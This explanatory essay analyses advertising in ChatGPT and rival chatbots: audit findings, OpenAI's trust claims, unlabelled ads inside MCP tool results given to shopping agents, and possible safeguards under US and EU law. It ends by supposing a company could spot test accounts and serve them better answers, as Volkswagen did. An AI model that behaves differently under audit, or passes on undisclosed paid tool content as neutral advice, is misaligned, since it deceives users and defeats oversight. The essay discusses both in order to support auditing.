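By July, ChatGPT was showing ads under health questions slightly more often than under questions overall. Deda found them on 28.7% of about 2,500 healthcare questions, compared with 25.9% of all questions. Google's AI Mode showed ads on only 2.6% of the same healthcare questions. About 95% of the ChatGPT ads matched the subject, so they did not appear because ChatGPT had failed to recognize it.

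The questions were all commercial, so they may have been closer to "best vitamin D tablets" than to "is this lump dangerous?" OpenAI may allow ads on the first kind and block them on the second. That would be reasonable, but much narrower than keeping ads away from health questions altogether.

The evidence on politics is weaker. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.8% of questions about news and politics, but many of those questions were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, where ads pose little problem for democracy.

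OpenAI now tells advertisers that its policy is to place ads only near chats that are safe and suitable for users and brands. It says safeguards should keep ads out of "sensitive user contexts" and leaves the details to its ads policies. A rule about contexts could be better than a list of topics, because a conversation about running can turn into one about an eating disorder, but it is more difficult for outsiders to check. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong* argues that sensitive subjects are harder for a chatbot than for a search engine, because people's conversations are personal and not just requests for facts.

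OpenAI still excludes users from ads if it knows or predicts that they are under 18. How well this works depends on how accurately it predicts age, and OpenAI has a financial reason not to classify too many adults as children. The audit by Lurie and her colleagues didn't test this exclusion, because it simulated people of different incomes and races but not teenagers.

The study did find a difference by income: for every extra $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%. At that rate, if an account from an area with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4% of conversations, an account from an area with a median income of $100,000 would see them in about 1.5%. This is surprising, because advertisers usually pay more to reach wealthier people. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern and did not claim that OpenAI targets poorer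 people on purpose. The accounts' conversations may have differed, or advertisers may have chosen certain places. If real accounts show the same pattern, the people least able to afford an ad-free plan see the most ads.

### OpenAI's own evidence

On March 26, six weeks after the first ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and improving relevance. In June, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the number of users closing ads had fallen by 50% since February, according to EMARKETER, citing Adweek.

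These results are encouraging, and only OpenAI could have produced them. But it did not define its trust measures or say how many people it studied, for how long, or whether it compared them with a group that saw no ads. Without these details, it is unclear what "no impact" means. Suppose OpenAI asked 10,000 people with ads and 10,000 without whether they trusted ChatGPT, and 70% of those without ads said yes. If ads lowered trust by one percentage point, the survey would probably not detect it, even though the drop would amount to about 11 million of ChatGPT's non-paying users.

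Six weeks is also a short time. On Pandora, a test of a month or two would have shown only about a third of the eventual fall in listening. ChatGPT's ads were also much rarer in March than they are now, so even a perfect measurement from that month would reveal little about today's ads.

The fall in dismissals has several possible explanations. The ads may have become more relevant, as OpenAI thinks. Users may have started ignoring the ads instead of closing them. Or the people who closed the most ads may no longer be seeing any. Suppose 10% of users dismiss 11% of the ads they see, and the other 90% dismiss 1%. The overall rate is 2%. If everyone in the first group turns off ads, upgrades or leaves, the rate falls to 1% without anyone liking the ads more.

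Clicks would help distinguish these explanations. People should click on more ads if the ads have improved, and on fewer if they have learned to ignore them. OpenAI could also use Google's method of showing the same ads to experienced users and newcomers. If the experienced users clicked on and dismissed fewer ads than the newcomers, they had probably stopped looking at them.

ChatGPT's total number of users has grown, which rules out a mass departure but not a smaller loss. Surveys don't show whether a smaller loss occurred. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) appeared around the time of the first ads, when few people had experienced them. No regulator appears to have published findings on whether ads have affected ChatGPT's answers.

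Even a published holdout would make advertising look worse for users than it is if ads fund a better free model or more free messages, because users without ads get these too. Like the test of answers described above, it would also not detect any harm from changing the model itself.

### Google, Microsoft and ads for AI agents

Google's AI Mode showed ads on 29% of Deda's questions, slightly more than ChatGPT, and 71% of those placements had two ads side by side. The advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in 11.5% of cases, about three times the rate in ChatGPT. This could be because Google has more advertisers, including many of the sites that an answer would cite anyway. The figures don't show whether Google's answers have become better or worse. There appears to be no similar count for Microsoft's Copilot, which also carries ads.

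Paid content can also reach a chatbot's answer without the chatbot's developer selling it. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping, get information from outside programs. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call tools on other companies' servers. If the runner asks an agent to find shoes and it calls a shopping tool, the tool's operator can put a paid product in the results. The agent's model then determines whether the answer mentions the product and whether it discloses that somebody paid to include it.

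In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads in November. They contacted 101,363 openly accessible servers, read the descriptions of their tools and called the tools that seemed safe to test. Only 579 servers, or 0.57%, showed evidence of ads. Ads were even rarer in tools that people download and run themselves, at 52 of 122,656 packages. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not test servers that require a login.

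Of the 6,499 ads the researchers found, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. In 42% of the ads, nothing named the advertiser, explained why the ad appeared, stated the commercial relationship or set the ad apart from unpaid results. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify came from the tools' own operators, often as affiliate links. The operators may therefore have added the commission afterwards to products that were good results anyway.

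The ads varied with what the user wanted. The researchers got almost the same ads when they repeated a question, but the overlap fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they changed only its purpose, for example from asking about something in general to asking to buy it. The labels didn't improve when the user was about to spend money.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured what the tools sent to the agent, but not what the agent told its user. A model might recognize an affiliate link and mention it, but it can't pass on a label it never received. Ordinary ad blockers offer little protection, since a widely used blocklist matched only 4.5% of the links. The runner could therefore get a paid recommendation from an agent whose developer sells no ads.

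## What could stop an ad business from worsening a chatbot?

No single safeguard would keep advertisers from influencing the answers and also stop the company from showing too many ads, collecting too much data or releasing a model that suits its ad business. Several safeguards also depend on the company keeping its promises.

### Separate systems and a ranking of priorities

OpenAI keeps the system that chooses ads separate from the one that writes answers. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports Awan as saying that the model has no information about when ads are present and can't refer to one unless the user asks about it. If this works as described, a shoe retailer can't change the advice the runner reads, however much it pays. For that to happen, somebody at OpenAI would have to connect the two systems, and colleagues would probably notice.

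But managers control both systems, deciding how many ads to show and which model writes the answers. The ads that Schoon reported in October, which appear while ChatGPT processes a request, gave OpenAI more ad space to sell without changing any answers. Managers could also choose a new model because it would increase ad revenue, without any advertiser influencing its answers.

Keeping ad revenue out of release decisions would solve the problem. OpenAI says it optimizes answers to be most helpful to the user, but it doesn't disclose which figures managers look at before a release.

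Awan also said that OpenAI ranks user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. Taken literally, this means no amount of revenue could justify any loss of trust. But managers can only act on losses they can measure. Suppose a change raises ad revenue by 5% and lowers trust by 0.3 percentage points, but OpenAI's survey can't detect a drop of less than one point. If the change doesn't seem to affect user value either, managers would decide based on advertiser value and revenue. Ten such changes could lower trust by three points without any of them appearing to break the rule.

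OpenAI enforces both safeguards itself and can change these policies, as Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* (2026) points out. The paper also reports that no independent party had audited the ad system as of March, though Fastline is a marketing agency and not an authority on software.

### A holdout, a cap and different bonuses

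OpenAI could detect the three-point loss by keeping some users permanently free of ads and comparing them with everyone else, as Facebook does with 0.5% of its users. The same share of OpenAI's non-paying users would be about 5.5 million people. At the current pace of $3 billion a year in ad revenue, exempting them would cost OpenAI about $15 million a year, which is small for a company that spends tens of billions.

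A holdout experiment would protect users better if OpenAI had to publish the results. In August, OpenAI said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", but gave no figures. It could commit in advance to publishing how many people in each group stay, how often they use ChatGPT and how much they trust it. Otherwise it could pick the most flattering measure or end the experiment when the results turned bad. Even then, a holdout would not detect harm from a model that got worse for both groups.

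A cap on ad load would limit clutter directly, and outsiders could check it by counting ads. However, a limit of one ad per answer wouldn't restrict the ad's size or how much it looks like advice. OpenAI plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, and Awan told The AI Ad Economy that he wanted ads to be "very native". A native ad takes on the form of the content around it. Awan may only mean that ads should suit a conversation, but a company that can't add more ads has more reason to make each one blend in.

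It is also hard to know where to set the cap. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a moderate cap can leave users better off than either a ban or no limit, but finding the right level requires cost and revenue figures that only the company has.

Bonuses can also affect whether managers choose to show more ads. In the earlier month-16 example, showing more ads raises revenue by about 5% over the first year but lowers it by about 7% in the third. A manager whose bonus depends on first-year ad revenue should approve the change, while one whose bonus depends on third-year revenue should reject it. OpenAI could also pay its ad staff a fixed salary, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests when important parts of a job are hard to measure.

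Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, US rules will require it to disclose how it pays its top executives, but not how it pays the product managers who run the tests.

### Paying to avoid ads

Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans see no ads, and OpenAI kept this arrangement when ads reached 31 European countries in August (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). But these plans protect fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's users from ads, because few people pay and the cheaper Go plan has ads.

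Ad-free subscriptions don't protect subscribers from a model that OpenAI chose for its effect on ad revenue if free users get the same model. But sharing a model gives free users some indirect protection, because each subscriber brings in far more money than a free user, and OpenAI would lose a lot if biased advice made subscribers cancel. OpenAI could avoid that risk by giving free users a separate model.

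### Leaving for a rival

People who can't or won't pay can use another chatbot. Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads in Google's Gemini app or in Grok as of May, although a December 2025 press report, which Google denied, said Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Any of these companies could introduce ads later, but as long as one good chatbot has none, OpenAI risks losing users by adding too many.

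The threat of users switching to a rival weakens as ChatGPT accumulates information about them, because they would have to explain everything again. If a user would pay $30 to avoid that chore and $1 a month to avoid the ads, switching would take 30 months to pay off, and few people would bother. If avoiding the chore were worth only $5, switching would pay off in five months.

Habit also makes it harder to switch to another chatbot. The runner knows how to phrase a question to ChatGPT, has the app on their home screen and may have connected it to a calendar.

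New users have no saved history to lose by choosing another chatbot, so OpenAI has to compete harder for them. That competition would protect everyone if all users saw the same number of ads. But software can set the number for each person, so a company could show few ads to new users and more to long-time users.

Switching chatbots would be easier if people could take their chat history with them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right to transfer data they have provided to one company to another. That covers what the runner typed, but generally not what ChatGPT inferred from it, such as a taste for cheap shoes. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time transfers. It doesn't apply to ChatGPT, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think it eventually could (*What ChatGPT's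 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

### What American law covers

The table shows where the main laws and proposals stand in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Harm it addresses | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive claims and disguised ads | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | In force |
| Senator Markey's inquiry | Secret commercial influence, misuse of chats | Nobody | Answers due February 12 |
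| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbot ads to minors | FTC and state attorneys general, as introduced | Passed a Senate committee in August |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hidden advertisers, risks to society | European Commission, with Ireland's regulator | Stricter duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 |
| EU privacy law | Tracking without permission | National data protection authorities | In force |

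The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If ChatGPT recommended a shoe because its maker had paid, without disclosing the payment, that would very likely be deceptive. A company can also break the law by making false claims that affect what customers do, so the FTC can enforce OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. But OpenAI could openly withdraw that promise, and after that it would mainly have to keep its ads recognizable.

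A slow decline is much harder to challenge. Suppose OpenAI goes from one ad per ChatGPT answer to three over several years, labels all of them and makes no false claims. Users wouldn't have been deceived, so the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused a substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. OpenAI could reply that users can see the ads, can leave, and get a free chatbot in return.

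In January, Senator Edward Markey (2026) of Massachusetts wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and five other AI companies about advertising. He noted that the FTC had deleted warnings about chatbots that exploit people's emotional attachment to sell them things. The deletion doesn't change the law, but companies now have less guidance on how the agency would apply it.

Senator Markey asked whether any commercial agreement would influence how the chatbots were trained or which products they recommended. He also asked OpenAI whether it would use sensitive conversations for advertising. He worried that someone could discuss a crisis without seeing an ad, then get ads based on that conversation later. But a single senator can't force a company to answer. His question about agreements also wouldn't cover a company that trained its model on the sales advertisers report without signing an agreement with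 any of them to do so.

Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to people under 18 through chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on August 5 (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, says the committee weakened some provisions and removed individuals' right to sue (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). There is no sign that the full Senate has voted on it, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, its supporters will have to start again. Even if it passes, the rules may take time, since the bill as introduced gave the FTC up to a year to write them (LegisLetter, *S. 4199*).

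For ChatGPT, the ban would change little at first, because OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to minors, but it would stop OpenAI from reversing that policy. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that rules only for minors push companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone. The group would prefer to give all users the same privacy protections. Supporters reply that the bill deliberately leaves out mandatory age checks, which have led courts to strike down similar laws.

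NYU Stern wants regulators to require companies to be transparent about how they train AI and integrate ads, and suggests building on a California law that requires disclosure of AI-generated content. The disclosure would also have to cover whether money affected the answer, since ChatGPT's users already know that an AI wrote it.

### Does the EU's Digital Services Act cover ChatGPT?

On August 31, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in that tier, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission classified it as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million.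 OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover, because the chatbot can also answer without searching the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from ordinary chat. They think the Commission could treat ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has tested this argument.

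OpenAI will have to publish a searchable archive of its ads in the EU. PPC Land says the archive must include each ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it was last shown. Journalists could use the archive to find scams or ads aimed at vulnerable groups. They could also estimate ad load by adding up each ad's reach. If the total for one month was 600 million, and 100 million people were eligible to see ads, the average person saw six different ads. The true ad load would be higher, since some people see the same ad more than once.

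The archive won't show the answers above the ads. Another DSA rule, Article 26, does more for the person looking at an ad, since it requires each ad to carry a label and name the advertiser when it appears. PPC Land's explanation of the search category says this rule binds online platforms but not search engines, while its *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) treats the rule as applying to ChatGPT. The first reading fits the wording of the law better. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform because people can build and share their own versions of it, so the Commission might yet apply the rules for both platforms and search engines.

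Hidden ads would still be illegal despite this gap. EU consumer law separately bans companies from disguising ads as independent content and from hiding payments that raise a product's position in search results.

The DSA's requirement that OpenAI assess and reduce "systemic risks" is the part of the law most likely to cover a gradual decline in the chatbot's quality. These risks include harm to people's fundamental rights, and the law lists a high level of consumer protection as one of those rights. OpenAI must also consider how its system for choosing ads affects the risks. A regulator could argue that a chatbot that nudges millions of people toward unnecessary purchases harms consumers even if everything it says is true. In July, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over addictive design, so it is willing to challenge features that don't deceive anyone.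 But the Commission would have to show a serious risk to society, and slightly worse shoe advice or a third ad may not qualify.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, more than it will earn from ads this year. But enforcement is slow. The Commission first fined the shopping platform Temu two years after placing it in the same tier. The DSA also doesn't yet apply in Norway, where OpenAI has launched ads.

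### Consent for tracking in Europe

European privacy law applies at an earlier stage, by limiting the data used for ads. A retailer generally needs a visitor's permission before its pixel can store a tracking cookie. The GDPR also applies when the retailer sends OpenAI hashed email addresses through the Conversions API.

OpenAI also asks European users for permission to personalize their ads. People who refuse still get ads based on the current conversation and their approximate location, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*. Consent therefore protects privacy but doesn't limit the number of ads. Refusals may also make conversion tracking less accurate, which would reduce what advertisers will pay. If the prediction about measurement is right, this should weaken the incentive to show more ads. But OpenAI might try to make up for lower prices by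 selling more ads.

### What auditors would need to see

Laws against hidden influence are useful only if somebody can detect it. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

*influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance without it*

If ChatGPT recommends a sponsor's shoe in 36% of answers with ads and 30% without, the influence is six percentage points. Auditors can easily measure the 36%, but to measure the 30% they need a version of the chatbot that the commercial interest never affected. How they get that version depends on the kind of influence they suspect.

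| Suspicion | What auditors would need |
|---|---|
| Ads change the answers of the current model | Matching accounts with ads on and off, and permission to ask thousands of questions |
| Web search favors advertisers' pages | Records of which pages the system found and how it ranked them |
| Managers chose the model that sells more | The rejected versions, and the figures managers saw |
| The company trained the model on reported sales | The training data and the rules for rewarding answers |

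Outsiders could run the first test now if OpenAI allowed it. The others require access to OpenAI's systems and records. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as a neutral answer, because a model may favor famous brands that paid nothing. Qiu and Mei add that common measures of quality detect false statements but miss omissions. In the shoe case, an auditor should check whether the chatbot still mentions that the old pair is good for another 200 miles.

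The DSA will provide some of this access by letting researchers approved by regulators request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. The DSA also lets other researchers collect publicly accessible data, but this is less useful for studying ChatGPT than a social network because most of ChatGPT's answers appear in private conversations. The process for requesting internal data has also started badly. PPC Land reports that six of the eight applications Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn.

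OpenAI will also have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor will check whether OpenAI has met its duties under the DSA, which is a narrower question than whether the chatbot's advice has got worse. Auditors have a reason not to upset the company that pays them.

A company could recognize test accounts and give them better answers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Auditors could make this harder by also collecting answers from volunteers' everyday use of ChatGPT.
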